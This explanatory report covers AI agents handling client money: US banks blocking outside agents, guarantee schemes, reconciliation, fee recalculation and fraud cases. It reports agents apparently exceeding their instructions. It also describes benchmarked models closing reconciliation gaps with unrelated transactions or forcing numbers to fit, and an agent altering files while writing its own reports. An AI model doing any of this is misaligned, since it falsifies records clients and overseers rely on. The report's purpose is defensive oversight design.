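The public learned in October 2026 that large American institutions were refusing to let outside agents move money. The immediate cause seems to have been Muse, a personal assistant that Meta launched in September. According to The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?*, people downloaded it more than 10 million times in its first weeks.

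JPMorgan announced its block on outside AI agents on 13 October. They can still read balances through a connector such as Plaid, which links apps to bank accounts, but they cannot send money or pay bills. The bank has set no date for changing this, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). Citigroup confirmed a similar policy three days later. Bank of America also restricted agents and wants a person to approve money leaving an account. It is working with agent companies so that customers can trace funds an agent has moved, according to Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026). Wells Fargo's new terms allow outside agents at the customer's own risk.

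The broker Charles Schwab blocks outside agents that log in as clients, and is building its own connections that will let agents read balances and do research but not move money. Schwab plans to use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI systems to other software. The read-only restriction will come from the permissions Schwab sets, not from the protocol itself, as IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out.

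On 22 October the news site Axios reported that banks had found agents operating inside customer accounts and that some had apparently exceeded their instructions. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, confirmed the same day that banks were blocking agents, but the claim about exceeded instructions came from Axios. In many cases customers had handed over their own passwords. A banking source quoted in Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* said that such activity is not automatically unauthorised. Morgan Stanley, which also blocks agents, said it had seen no rogue ones on its platforms.

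The reports are good evidence that people were sharing passwords with agents. The evidence that agents were diverting funds is weak, because the reports gave no count of affected accounts and Gulf News found no confirmed case of a customer losing money.

Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the broker blocks ten to twenty attempts a week by major agents, according to Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*. That is very few for a large broker, but the figure includes only attempts by agents that Schwab recognised. A senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to tell agents apart and to distinguish an agent the customer authorised from one that has gone rogue, Mother Jones reports.

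The technology investor David Sacks argued that customers should be able to connect the agents they choose. In remarks quoted by The Blaze (2026), he said that most of the activity was customers sharing passwords so that agents could act for them, not a cyberattack. He pointed out that Muse users can connect American Express to their agent and can limit or withdraw the access. Sacks called read-only access a sensible first step and agreed that full access with a customer's password was a different category of risk.

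Competition is another argument for allowing agents in. One estimate cited by National Law Review put the cost to banks at $47 billion a year if agents move customers' low-interest deposits elsewhere. JPMorgan is piloting Smart Cash, its own tool for moving customers' money to earn more, according to The Paypers. A bank that blocks outside agents may be protecting both its customers and its deposits, and the policy alone is not enough to tell which mattered more. Shared passwords are a security problem whatever the bank's motive.

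Blocking agents can also make customers less safe. A customer who wants an agent to pay bills, and whose bank offers no approved way to do it, may share a password and lose the protection of every limit described above. Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* that some smaller American banks are giving agents access. Singapore's financial regulator has told the public not to give agents their account details, but it is also planning a "Know Your Agent" protocol so that agents can eventually transact securely. The Business Times notes that banks currently have little idea who an agent is or what its owner has authorised it to do.

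American rules on third-party access to bank account data are unsettled. In 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule requiring banks to share account data, free, with third parties that a customer had authorised. A federal court stopped the bureau from enforcing it, and in August 2026 the bureau sent a proposed revision for government review. The open questions include whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's authorised representative. The answers will affect how easily a client can connect an outside agent.

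### Deposits and insurance behind a mandate

Limits reduce losses but don't reimburse the client for those that still occur. An agent that got 99.99% of the example firm's payments right would still get ten wrong every month. A group including researchers from Microsoft and Google DeepMind calls this problem the "guarantee gap", because safety work makes failures rarer but gives the client no enforceable promise.

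The Agentic Risk Standard, a proposal described in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026), borrows from older financial arrangements. For ordinary work such as writing a report, a third party holds the fee in escrow until someone has verified the work. For work with client funds, the provider must deposit collateral before the agent can access the money. An insurer can also take on the risk for a premium and promise to reimburse the client.

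The example firm could not deposit $20 million in collateral to cover its worst day, since it collects only $2.5 million a year in fees. An insurer could accept a smaller sum if it knew how likely such a day was, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody yet has accurate models for pricing this risk. A ceiling on the firm's daily payments would make insurance cheaper by limiting the largest possible claim.

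Hua and colleagues have built a working scheme that checks an agent's actions against a rule its provider has promised to follow. The provider writes the rule in a form that a program can test, such as no payment above $1,000 and none to anyone off the approved list. It records a digital fingerprint of the rule on a blockchain, so that it cannot change the rule unnoticed, and deposits a reserve. While the agent works, the provider's software logs each action and sends the client a signed fingerprint of the log. A client who spots a violation files a claim with a small bond. An independent verifier then compares the log with the fingerprints and applies the rule. If the agent broke the rule, the client receives a fixed payout. If the provider fails to produce a matching log within three days, the client wins by default.

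The researchers tested the scheme on recordings of agents in three benchmarks. It found at least one violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained any. This rose to 79.8% after the researchers made some of the agents record facts such as the user's consent in a structured form. The scheme raised false alarms in about 7% of runs without violations.

Those detection rates probably overstate how well the scheme would work in practice. It detected violations in more than 90% of the 427 runs in which an attacker had manipulated the agent. But the researchers knew the attacks when they wrote the rules, and one rule banned a particular phishing link that a real provider would not know in advance. In the other 282 runs, nearly all of them customer-service work, the scheme detected violations in 18% at first and 59% with the better records.

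Even with perfect logs, the scheme cannot detect some failures. The verifier can confirm that $400 went to an approved plumber, but not that the plumber did the work. If an agent can run general computer commands, the log contains each command but not everything the command did. The scheme also relies on the provider to install the recording software honestly, so it offers little protection against a provider that designed the diversion. A dishonest provider could also provoke violations in its own accounts and claim the reserve before any real client does.

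The client also has to notice the violation before anyone checks it. A client would probably file a claim over a $2,000 payment to a stranger, but won't file one over a loss of 42 cents a month that they overlook.

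## Keeping independent records and reconciling them

Clients overlook small losses, so someone else has to look for missing money. They do this by reconciliation, which means comparing two records of the same money, kept by different parties, and explaining every difference. The comparison is useful only if the agent could not have written both records. That was not the case in the simulation by Lu and colleagues, where the agent wrote the reports and altered the company files.

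### What to record for each transaction

The table lists seven items to keep for every transaction, none of which the agent writes. The example is the $400 payment to the plumber.

| Item | For the plumber's payment | Who writes it | How a later change would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's instruction | "Pay this invoice", with the invoice and the time | The client's app, which also sends the client a copy | The client's copy is different |
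| Mandate version | Version 3, in force since 1 March | The custodian, when the client approves a change | The client's copy of version 3 is different |
| Model version | The exact name and settings of the model | The provider's release system | The model company's usage records name another model |
| Tool call | The order as the agent sent it | A gateway, meaning software that passes orders from the agent to the custodian | A number is missing from the sequence, or a fingerprint does not match |
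| Recipient | The plumber's name and account number | The custodian, from the order it received | The gateway's copy or the plumber's bank has another account |
| Amount | $400 | The custodian | The gateway's copy or the client's statement has another sum |
| Custodian's confirmation | A reference number and the time of the debit | The custodian, which sends it directly to the checker | The custodian cannot find the reference |

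All seven items should carry the same transaction number, so that a checker can start from any debit and find the instruction behind it. The checker needs the mandate version to know which limits applied, since a $1,200 payment breaks a $1,000 cap unless the client had raised the cap the day before. The model version helps show whether a run of bad payments began with a software update. The recipient and amount appear in both the tool call and the custodian's record. If these details differ between the two records, something changed the order after the agent sent it.

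The provider runs the gateway and the release system, so their records need extra protection. A common method uses digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a piece of text. Changing one character produces a different code. The gateway chains the records together by adding the fingerprint of each record to the next one. If someone edits record 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy stored in record 501.

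A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint after editing a record. The gateway should therefore send the last fingerprint of each day to the custodian or an outside accountant, so that the checker can recalculate the chain and compare the result with the outside copy. This reveals changes made after the gateway wrote a record, but it cannot show that the record was true in the first place. It also misses payments that never went through the gateway. Those appear in the custodian's list of debits without a matching tool call, and any such debit needs an explanation.

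American regulators required a paper version of this idea long before AI agents existed. A rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations requires certain investment companies to record dealings with the securities in their care on serially numbered forms, and to send each form to an officer who is not authorised to handle the securities. That officer can detect a missing form from a gap in the numbers, without having to trust the people who handle the securities.

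### Comparing three records

A three-way reconciliation compares the agent's ledger, the custodian's statement and a separate calculation of what each client is owed. The checker at the example firm could do this every business day, as follows.

1. Choose a cut-off, such as midnight on 31 March, and take all three records as they stood at that moment.
2. Get the statement directly from the custodian, through a connection that the agent and the provider's staff cannot alter. A copy forwarded by the agent is not an independent record.
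3. Calculate the sum owed to each client. Start from the last balance the checker confirmed, add deposits and income, then subtract the payments the client asked for and the fee in the contract. Ordinary software can do this without using the agent's ledger.
4. Match each entry in the agent's ledger to one in the custodian's statement by reference number, account and amount. For investments, compare the number of units, because prices change during the day.
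5. Compare the three balances for each client, then the three totals for the firm.
6. List every difference with its date and the name of the person who has to explain it. Correct mistakes with new entries and leave the old ones visible.

Comparing only the totals can miss a payment taken from the wrong client's money, so providers should not stop there, though some would prefer to because it is much quicker. The next table shows an example, leaving out fees and interest. Three clients start with $50,000 each in cash, and client A asks the agent to pay a plumber $400. The agent pays the right plumber but takes the money from client B.

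| Client | Agent's ledger | Custodian's statement | Sum owed to the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50,000 | $50,000 | $49,600 |
| B | $49,600 | $49,600 | $50,000 |
| C | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $149,600 | $149,600 | $149,600 |

All three totals agree, although client A has $400 too much and client B has $400 too little. The agent's ledger and the custodian's statement also agree for each client, because the custodian carried out the order as the agent sent it. Only the last column shows the mistake, because it comes from the clients' instructions. The plumber has been paid, so he will not report a problem this time.

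### When timing explains a gap

Many differences between records are harmless and arise only because two parties record the same payment on different days. Suppose a client asks the agent to pay a plumber on 31 March. The agent sends the order that evening, after the custodian's deadline for same-day payments, and the custodian debits the account on 1 April.

| At the end of | Agent's ledger | Custodian's statement | Sum owed to the client | Difference at the custodian |
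|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | $49,600 | $50,000 | $49,600 | $400 too much |
| 1 April | $49,600 | $49,600 | $49,600 | None |

The checker should test the "timing" explanation against the next statement, which should show a $400 debit to the plumber's account with the same reference number. If the debit went to another account, the balances would still agree on 1 April, but the explanation would be wrong.

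Timing differences are routine at the example firm's scale. If one in twenty of its roughly 3,300 daily payments missed the deadline, about 165 differences would appear each evening and clear the next business day. Share purchases also create differences until the cash and shares change hands.

A checker who looks only at the total gap between the records can miss a real loss. If the gap stays near $60,000 every night, it may consist of new payments each time, or it may include a $5,000 payment that never arrived. The total can also look steady when someone covers a shortfall in one client's account with a second client's money, then covers the second client's shortfall with a third's, which accountants call lapping. Tracking each difference by its reference number exposes both problems, because an old item either stays on the list or disappears without the debit that should have closed it.

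### Small differences and old ones

Even good software leaves some entries unmatched. If it matched 99.9% of the example firm's 1 million monthly entries, 1,000 would remain. At ten minutes each, investigating them would take about 167 hours, or one person's full working month. Most firms therefore set a tolerance, a difference small enough to leave for later.

The danger is that nobody goes back to check the small differences. Suppose the firm ignores any difference below $1 per client per month. Up to 99 cents could then leave each of 10,000 accounts every month without anyone asking why, a total of about $119,000 a year. An extra basis point in fees, at 42 cents per client, would be well below the limit.

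The checker should therefore use the tolerance only to decide what to investigate first. It should keep small differences on the list and add them up across all clients each month. Genuine rounding differences go in both directions and largely cancel out, whereas 10,000 differences of 42 cents in the same direction probably have one cause. The checker should also total shortages and surpluses separately, because if one client is missing $5,000 and another has $5,000 too much, the net difference is zero but both accounts are wrong.

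Writing off a difference means accepting it as a loss and closing the item. This can be reasonable once someone knows the cause, but doing so earlier destroys the evidence of a pattern. If a client is missing 42 cents, the provider can refund it at once from its own money and keep the item open until someone finds out where the missing money went.

The age of a difference is as informative as its size. At the example firm, a difference one business day old is probably a payment in transit. After two days, a named person should trace it with the custodian. After five, the firm should treat it as a possible shortfall, tell someone outside the team that runs the agent, and stop similar payments from that account. These limits are only a starting point, because foreign payments can take longer. An item's age should always run from the original transaction, because restarting the count whenever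 someone offers a new explanation would make the limits useless.

### Why the agent should not reconcile its own books

Tests of language models on accounting work give a provider several reasons not to hand the 1,000 unmatched entries to the agent, even though it has already read the invoices and would cost far less than an employee.

In AccountingBench, a 2025 test by the New York research team Penrose Labs, AI models kept the books of a real software company using a year of its financial data. The researchers compared the models' monthly results with those of a human accountant. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). Errors then built up over the following months until the balances were off by more than 15%, or about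 half a million dollars.

Penrose also reported that when the balances did not match, some models used unrelated transactions to close the gap. This is worse than failing to reconcile. A checker who sees an open gap of $400 knows that something is wrong. If the agent fills it with another client's $400 refund, the gap disappears from the list of open items and the records show a false purpose for the refund.

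These models are now more than a year old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. More recently, *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on invented businesses. Given a bundle of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents, each model had to write the ledger entries, name the documents that supported each one and produce a final balance sheet. In 230 of the 710 bundles, the researchers had planted a contradiction, such as two different closing balances for the same account. In those cases, the model was supposed to report the problem and leave the balance sheet blank.

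The best model, GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, produced a fully correct balance sheet for 46% of the 480 consistent bundles. Some of the other models failed mainly at adding up. When the researchers' software totalled DeepSeek Chat's entries, the balance sheet was right in 47% of cases, but the one the model reported was right in only 7%. A provider can avoid these addition errors by using ordinary software to calculate every balance.

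Linking an entry to its evidence was harder. In a smaller set of tests on Gemini 3 Flash, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. Stronger citation instructions reduced this by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents reduced it by 26. The example firm's gateway should therefore attach the invoice to the payment order when the agent sends the order. If the agent has to find the invoice a month later, it may choose another one for the same amount, and a duplicate payment could then look legitimate.

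Tumpati and colleagues told models that their balance sheets did not agree with their own entries and gave them one chance to revise. Three models then improved their rate of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points, but became worse at spotting the contradictions planted in the documents. Claude Haiku 4.5's detection rate fell by 52 points, or about 12 of the 23 contradictory bundles in this smaller set. Qwen 3 235B's fell by 17 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 13, though the Gemini drop could be chance in so small a sample. The researchers say the feedback pushed models to make the numbers fit when they should have questioned the documents. A provider that tells its agent to bring all reconciliation differences to zero would create the same pressure.

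The benchmark is limited because its documents are invented and unusually clean, and its six models do not include the strongest systems of late 2026. No model scored above 85% in *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026), a test by DualEntry, which sells accounting software. AI can also help when accountants stay in charge. Public Accountant describes a Stanford and MIT study in which accountants who used AI tools closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner without a loss of quality.

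Even a much more accurate agent should not check its own work. If it mistook a quotation for a bill when it paid, it will probably repeat the mistake when it looks for an explanation. If the provider scores it on having few errors, it also has an incentive not to find any. At the example firm, ordinary software should do the matching, and a second AI system could suggest explanations for the unmatched items. A person who cannot make payments should then decide whether to close each item. The second system should preferably use a different model, since two copies of the same model may misread an invoice in the same way.

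### Asking the bank directly

Two large frauds, neither involving AI, show what can happen when nobody confirms a balance with the institution that is supposed to hold the money.

Bernard Madoff's investment business in New York collapsed in December 2008. Its clients' latest statements added up to about $65 billion, but the firm had not bought the securities listed on them. It was its clients' adviser, broker and custodian, so the same people produced the statements, trade confirmations and ledgers, and a client who compared these documents would have found that they agreed. An investigator could have asked the central depository that records American brokers' shareholdings and learned that Madoff's account held none of these securities. The outside accountant who had approved the firm's books every year later pleaded guilty to fraud.

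Wirecard, a German payments company, reported holding €1.9 billion in accounts at two real, independent banks in the Philippines. In June 2020 both banks said that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents confirming the balances were false. Wirecard then admitted that the money probably did not exist.

The example firm's checker should therefore contact the custodian using details from a public register, not from the provider. The checker should ask for a list of all accounts, because a provider could leave one out of its own list, and then compare a sample of balances with the statements that clients received. If a client's copy differs from the checker's, one of them did not come from the custodian.

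### What American rules require

American rules now require some of these checks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, last amended its custody rule in 2009, after the frauds by Madoff and another financier, Allen Stanford, according to Katten's *SEC proposes amendments to the Custody Rule*. The rule covers investment advisers that must register with the SEC.

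Under the SEC's *§ 275.206(4)–2* (2011), an adviser has custody of a client's money if it may withdraw that money by instructing the custodian. If the example firm were a registered adviser, it would appear to have custody, because its agent can pay bills from clients' accounts. A bank, broker or other qualified custodian would still have to hold the money, and the firm would need good grounds to believe that the custodian sends every client a statement of all transactions at least quarterly. If the firm also sent its own statements, it would have to urge clients to compare the two.

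A quarterly statement is a slow way to detect diverted funds. Even under the sample mandate's daily cap, an agent could empty a $50,000 account more than two months before the statement arrives.

The rule also requires a surprise examination each year, in which an independent accountant verifies the clients' money and securities on an unannounced date that changes from year to year. The accountant must report any serious discrepancy to the SEC within one business day. The SEC's *Rule 206(4)-2 Supporting Statement* (2025) confirms that these duties still apply and estimates that 1,875 advisers undergo the examination. At most of them, the SEC expects it to cover only about 5% of clients, because the others have not given the adviser such wide powers. The example firm's agent can make payments for all 10,000 clients, so the accountant would have many more accounts to verify.

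Fees are the weak point because an adviser does not need a surprise examination if its only power over client money is to deduct its own fee. A provider whose agent charged for advice but did not pay the client's bills could therefore avoid the examination. The client would then have only the quarterly statement to compare with the contract.

The rule is stricter if the custodian belongs to the same group as the adviser, as it did in Madoff's case. An accountant must then report on the custodian's internal controls every year and verify that its records reconcile with those of a custodian outside the group. The accountant must also be registered with and inspected by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies.

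The SEC proposed changes to the rule on 1 October 2026 and asked for comments by 7 December, according to Dechert's *Proposed Custody Rules For Investment Advisers And Registered Funds* (2026). The existing duties apply until the SEC adopts a new version. Dechert warns that the proposed treatment of advisers with authority to trade could make the rule much broader, which would matter to providers whose agents buy and sell investments.

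A proposed SEC rule change would let more accountants do the work. Proskauer's *SEC Proposes Custody Rule Modernizations For Investment Advisers And Investment Companies* (2026) explains that the SEC would still require an independent accountant, but the accountant would no longer have to be registered with the oversight board and inspected by it. The SEC reasons that the board's inspections focus on audits of listed companies and do not cover work done only for the custody rule. That is a fair point, although the current requirement does at least exclude accountants who have never faced any inspection.

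The proposal would also let advisers hold clients' crypto assets themselves when no permitted custodian will take them, which would remove the custodian's separate record. Legal 500's *SEC Proposes to Modernize Custody Rules, Including as to Crypto Assets* (2026) lists several safeguards for these cases. At least two people, one of them a manager, would have to authorise each transfer, which seems to rule out an agent moving the assets alone. The adviser would also send clients a quarterly statement with the blockchain address of their assets. A client who knows how to look up the address could check the balance without relying on the adviser.

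### What British rules require

In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sets rules for investment firms that hold clients' money. A firm must keep that money separate from its own, reconcile its records every business day and cover any shortfall from its own funds.

On 7 May 2026, a new chapter of the FCA's rulebook, CASS 15, tightened the rules for payment firms and issuers of electronic money. Pangea Consulting's *Preparing your firm for CASS 15* explains that the chapter brings them closer to the standards for investment firms. This could affect agents that pay bills, because their providers may briefly hold customers' money between collecting it and paying it out. A provider that leaves all the money at an outside bank may need a different licence or face different duties, so it has to establish which rules apply before it designs its checks.

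A firm under CASS 15 must compare the customer money it believes it holds with the amount it is required to hold, according to Retail Banker International's *CASS15 new safeguarding rules explained*. Johnston Carmichael's *CASS 15* describes internal reconciliations, between the firm's own records, and external ones, against records kept by others. The firm must reconcile at least once every business day. It also sends the FCA a monthly return and keeps a file of documents that would help return customers' money quickly if it failed, according to Financial Institutions News. One director or senior manager must take responsibility for these duties and report to the board, as Buckingham Capital Consulting's *CASS 15 after implementation* (2026) notes.

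The FCA's safeguarding rules do not require reconciliations at weekends or on bank holidays, according to Linklaters' *FCA confirms tougher safeguarding rules for payments and e-money*, but an agent keeps working on those days. Over Easter, a faulty agent with a $2,000 daily cap could take $10,000 from one client in the five days between checks on Thursday evening and Tuesday evening. A provider whose agent pays bills at weekends therefore has good reason to reconcile then too.

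Most firms also need a yearly audit of these arrangements. Linklaters reports an exemption for firms that have not had to protect more than £100,000 at any time in the previous 53 weeks. The example firm, with $500 million, would be far above that limit, but a start-up testing its agent with two such clients could be exempt. Firms have six months after the audit period ends to deliver their first report, so there is little public evidence yet of how well the new checks work. The FCA plans a second stage of reform, which Lewis Silkin's *FCA sets out changes to safeguarding rules for payments and e-money firms* (2025) calls the Post-Repeal Regime.

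A firm can pass a daily reconciliation of this kind while overcharging every customer. Suppose the example firm's agent takes $21.25 from a client when the agreed fee is $20.83. If the provider's software also reduces the sum owed to the client by $21.25, the money held and the money owed still match. The checker will find the 42-cent overcharge only if they calculate the sum owed from the contract.

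## Checking that every fee was agreed and correctly calculated

Recalculating a fee means using the contract and the custodian's data to work out what the charge should have been, then comparing that with the sum taken. Ordinary software can do the arithmetic for all 10,000 of the example firm's clients in seconds. It is harder to get the rate, balance and dates from someone other than the agent or the provider.

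### How to recalculate a fee

The checker can follow these steps each month, once the fees have left the accounts.

1. Take the rate from the signed contract, including any discount, cap or later amendment.
2. Take the balance from the custodian, for the date the contract names. Some contracts use the balance at the end of the period and others use the daily average. Leave out any holdings that the contract exempts from the fee.
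3. Count the days for which the client owes a fee, using the custodian's opening and closing dates for the account.
4. Calculate the fee and subtract any credit that the contract promises.
5. Ask the custodian for every debit that went to the provider or its sister firms, whatever the description.
6. Compare the two sums for each client, and add up the differences across all clients, however small they are.

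For a contract with a single rate, the formula is:

fee = balance × yearly rate × days charged ÷ days in the year

The example firm charges in equal twelfths, so the last part becomes 1 ÷ 12, and the fee on $50,000 is $20.83 in every full month. Under a contract that counts actual days, the same client would pay $21.23 in a 31-day month and $19.18 in a 28-day February. A checker who assumed the wrong method could mistake a correct $21.23 for an overcharge. They could also accept a debit of $21.25 as the normal fee for a long month, when the firm had actually charged an annual rate of 0.51%.

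The fee also depends on the day-count method, which the contract should state. If the provider counted actual days but divided by 360, the yearly fee would rise from $250 to $253.47, an increase of about $35,000 across all clients.

### Tiered fees

Many advisers charge a lower rate on the larger part of a balance. This was the usual arrangement among the firms described in the SEC's *Division of Examinations Observations* (2021), a staff notice on fee calculations. For a fee with n tiers, the formula is:

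fee = (r₁ × B₁ + r₂ × B₂ + … + rₙ × Bₙ) × days charged ÷ days in the year

Here r₁ is the yearly rate for the first tier and B₁ is the part of the balance that falls in it, and so on. The part in any tier is the smaller of the balance and the tier's upper limit, minus the tier's lower limit. If the balance doesn't reach the tier, the part is zero.

Suppose the example firm had three tiers and a client with $120,000.

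| Tier | Yearly rate | Part of the balance | Yearly fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $50,000 | 0.50% | $50,000 | $250 |
| Next $50,000 | 0.40% | $50,000 | $200 |
| Above $100,000 | 0.30% | $20,000 | $60 |
| Total | | $120,000 | $510 |

The client owes $42.50 a month. If the agent ignored the tiers and charged 0.50% on everything, the yearly fee would be $600.

Some contracts instead apply the rate of the highest tier reached to the whole balance, which would make this client's fee only $360. Under that method, undervaluing an account can raise the fee. A client with $101,000 owes $303 a year, but would pay $396 if the agent valued the account at $99,000.

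Advisers often combine a family's accounts so that more of the money qualifies for the lower rates. The industry calls this householding. Under the table's rates, a couple with $60,000 each would pay $580 a year if the agent treated their accounts separately and $510 if it combined them.

### An extra two basis points

Suppose the example firm's agent charges 0.52% a year when the contract allows 0.50%. A client with $50,000 then pays $21.67 a month instead of $20.83. Few clients would notice the extra 84 cents, but the firm's clients together lose about $100,000 a year.

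Whether the checker finds this depends on where the inputs come from. In each row of the table, the client has paid $21.67.

| Source of the rate and the balance | Expected fee | Sum taken | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract (0.50%) and custodian ($50,000) | $20.83 | $21.67 | $0.84 |
| Agent's rate table (0.52%) and custodian ($50,000) | $21.67 | $21.67 | None |
| Contract (0.50%) and agent's ledger ($52,000) | $21.67 | $21.67 | None |

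In the second row, the checker only repeats the agent's calculation using the agent's own rate, so it would report 10,000 correct fees. The third row shows a different overcharge of the same size, in which the agent uses the agreed rate but its ledger overstates the balance by 4%.

A contract supplied by the provider can be unreliable too. The SEC alleged in a complaint that an adviser named Elstun overcharged clients by more than $360,000, partly by charging fees to "manage" their bank balances, homes and vehicles. It also alleged that he had his staff fabricate agreements with false fee percentages and gave them to SEC examiners. The checker should therefore use the client's copy of the contract, or one sent directly to the custodian when the client signed.

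### Missed discounts at Wells Fargo

A wrong fee rate can last for years, as a large case that did not involve AI shows. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wells Fargo Clearing Services, LLC* (2023), two Wells Fargo advisory firms and their predecessors overcharged about 10,945 accounts by more than $26.8 million, or roughly $2,450 per account, between at least 2002 and December 2022. The firms settled without admitting or denying the findings.

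The errors began when clients opened their accounts. Some advisers agreed to charge less than the standard rate and wrote the lower rate on the paper agreement. Other employees then had to enter it into a computer system by hand. In some cases they did not, and the billing software kept using the wrong rate. At Wells Fargo, each adviser received an automatic notice with the new account's details, including the rate, but the firm did not require anyone to check it.

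From 2009, Wells Fargo compared new accounts with their agreements only if they held more than $250,000. In September 2014 it extended the check to every new account opened on paper forms, but it did not go back to the older ones. The size limit was not the only problem, because nine of the 21 overcharged accounts that Wells Fargo had opened itself and later found in Connecticut had been large enough for the original check.

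Wells Fargo first learned of the problem in autumn 2018 from an inquiry by Connecticut's Department of Banking, which later identified three accounts as possibly overcharged. The firm reviewed more than 57,000 Connecticut agreements by hand and found 145 overcharged accounts. In 2022 it developed software to look for handwritten or typed changes in the agreements for about 2.2 million accounts nationwide, and found another 10,800 overcharged accounts. The state's inquiry came at least 16 years after the first overcharges, and some clients kept overpaying for four years after it.

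The SEC (2023) announced a penalty of $35 million, and clients received about $40 million, including interest.

Recalculating fees from the rates in the billing system would not have revealed the errors, because those rates were wrong. A small sample would probably have missed the problem too. About one account in 200 was affected, so a random sample of 100 would have had about a 61% chance of including no affected accounts. A provider that stores each client's agreed rate as data when the client signs can check every account every month, without having to search for handwritten terms later.

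Citigroup had a similar problem. It overcharged at least 60,000 advisory clients by about $18 million because it had not compared the rates in its computers with those in the contracts, according to the SEC's *Citigroup Paying $18 Million for Overbilling Clients* (2017). It had also misplaced some contracts. Because nobody can recalculate a fee without the contract, the example firm's checker should record a missing contract as a failed check and stop the fee until the client confirms the rate.

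### Common faults

SEC staff have published two notices on problems with fees. *Overview of the Most Frequent Advisory Fee and Expense Compliance Issues* (2018) covers the six problems that examiners found most often in more than 1,500 examinations over two years, according to Tannenbaum Helpern's *Top Six Advisory Fee and Expense Deficiencies Identified by OCIE*. For the 2021 notice, staff carried out about 130 examinations focused on fees and found deficiencies in most of them. The 2021 notice gives no total for the money involved.

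Missed discounts appear in both. The National Law Review lists overcharges in the 2018 notice by advisers who did not combine household accounts or did not lower the rate once an account had grown large enough. A missed discount is hard to spot because the amount looks normal. If one of the example firm's clients had negotiated 0.40%, the correct fee would be $16.67, but a debit of $20.83 would match what everyone else pays.

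Double charging usually came from an oversight, such as changing the billing practice without updating a system. Suppose the example firm switches from charging at the start of each month to charging at the end. If the old instruction is still running, clients pay for April on 1 April and again on 30 April. Each debit of $20.83 is correct by itself, so the checker has to record which days each fee covers and look for days the client has paid for twice.

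A wrong valuation can produce a wrong fee even when the rate is right. The SEC staff found advisers using out-of-date balances or the wrong valuation date, or including assets they had promised to exclude. One example in the 2018 notice was charging on an asset's original cost when the contract specified its market value (Dorsey & Whitney, 2018). At the example firm, a client might withdraw $20,000 on 20 March, leaving $30,000. If the contract uses the month-end balance, the March fee is $12.50, but an agent using the February balance would take $20.83.

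Some advisers charged fees in advance and, when clients left, kept the unused part or returned it only to those who asked in writing. Some refunds came several years late. A client who paid April's fee in advance and left on 10 April would be owed $13.89 for the other 20 days. The checker can easily overlook such clients because they are no longer on the list of current accounts. The monthly check should therefore cover every account that closed in the past year. It should also cover suspended accounts, because Citigroup also took fees from accounts that clients had suspended.

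A provider can also leave the agreed fee unchanged and add another under a new name. The 2021 notice mentions platform administration fees that advisers had not disclosed and that clients could have avoided. A $2 monthly "platform fee" would bring the example firm $240,000 a year, and a checker who recalculated only the 0.50% fee would miss it. Step 5 therefore collects every debit to the provider's group. Each debit needs a matching clause in the contract, and the checker should count the whole amount as unauthorised if there is none. This check cannot find profit that the provider takes through cash holdings or trade prices, because the client pays no separate charge for it.

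Checking tips and delivery charges requires the shop's itemised receipt, sent to an address that the agent cannot edit. If the agent orders $60 of groceries and the custodian's statement shows a $72 payment to the shop, the extra $12 could be a delivery charge, a tip or a more expensive product. The agent's own summary is not enough, since the models that Ling and colleagues tested often left service fees out of offers. The client can also set a rule in advance, such as allowing delivery charges up to $5 but no tips without approval.

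SEC staff saw fewer billing errors at advisers with one central billing process than at those where individual employees prepared their own bills. This is a reason to have software calculate every fee, although one wrong rate would then affect every client at once.

### Recent cases

A client can be overcharged even when the arithmetic is correct, if the provider leaves out a credit it owes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Papamarkou Wellner Asset Management, Inc* (July 2026) described a New York adviser that had promised to reduce clients' fees by any referral payments that it or its sister broker received for their investments. Six fund managers paid the broker a share of their management and performance fees, but the adviser credited clients only with the share of the management fees.

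Between 2019 and January 2022, the broker received about $775,000 from the performance fees, of which at least $282,921.82 should have gone to clients. The adviser agreed to pay $488,959.05 in total, without admitting the findings. A checker with the contract, the rate and the balance would still have missed this, because the payments went to the sister broker rather than through the clients' accounts. If a contract promises clients a credit for such payments, the checker should ask the companies that pay commission for a list of what they paid.

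An approval that appears to come from a client may also be fake. According to the SEC's *Eliseo Prisno and P/E Capital Investment Management Partners* (2025), a Chicago adviser and its chief executive charged clients more than $2.4 million in unauthorised fees between 2019 and 2023. The broker that held the accounts required clients to approve any extra fee themselves. The SEC alleged that the adviser sometimes got around this by logging in as the client.

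InvestmentNews' *SEC charges Chicago-based investment adviser with overbilling clients* (2025) reports that the complaint alleges the adviser created the clients' logins, redirected their security codes to its own devices, and used the accounts to approve new caps on its quarterly fees. It also alleges that some accounts paid more than 7% on average, against an agreed 2% to 2.4%, and that in some instances the fee request and the client's supposed approval came from the same internet address. The SEC's *Eliseo Prisno and P/E Capital Investment Management Partners* (2026) reports that the adviser and its chief executive consented to court judgments in March 2026 without admitting or denying the allegations. The court has yet to set the amounts they must pay.

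The fee rule in the sample mandate has a serious weakness. It lets only the client raise the limit, but an agent that holds the client's password or can read the client's security codes could approve the increase itself. The custodian should send requests to raise the limit, like its warnings about new recipients, to a device that neither the agent nor the provider can use. The checker should also look at where each approval came from and telephone a few of the clients.

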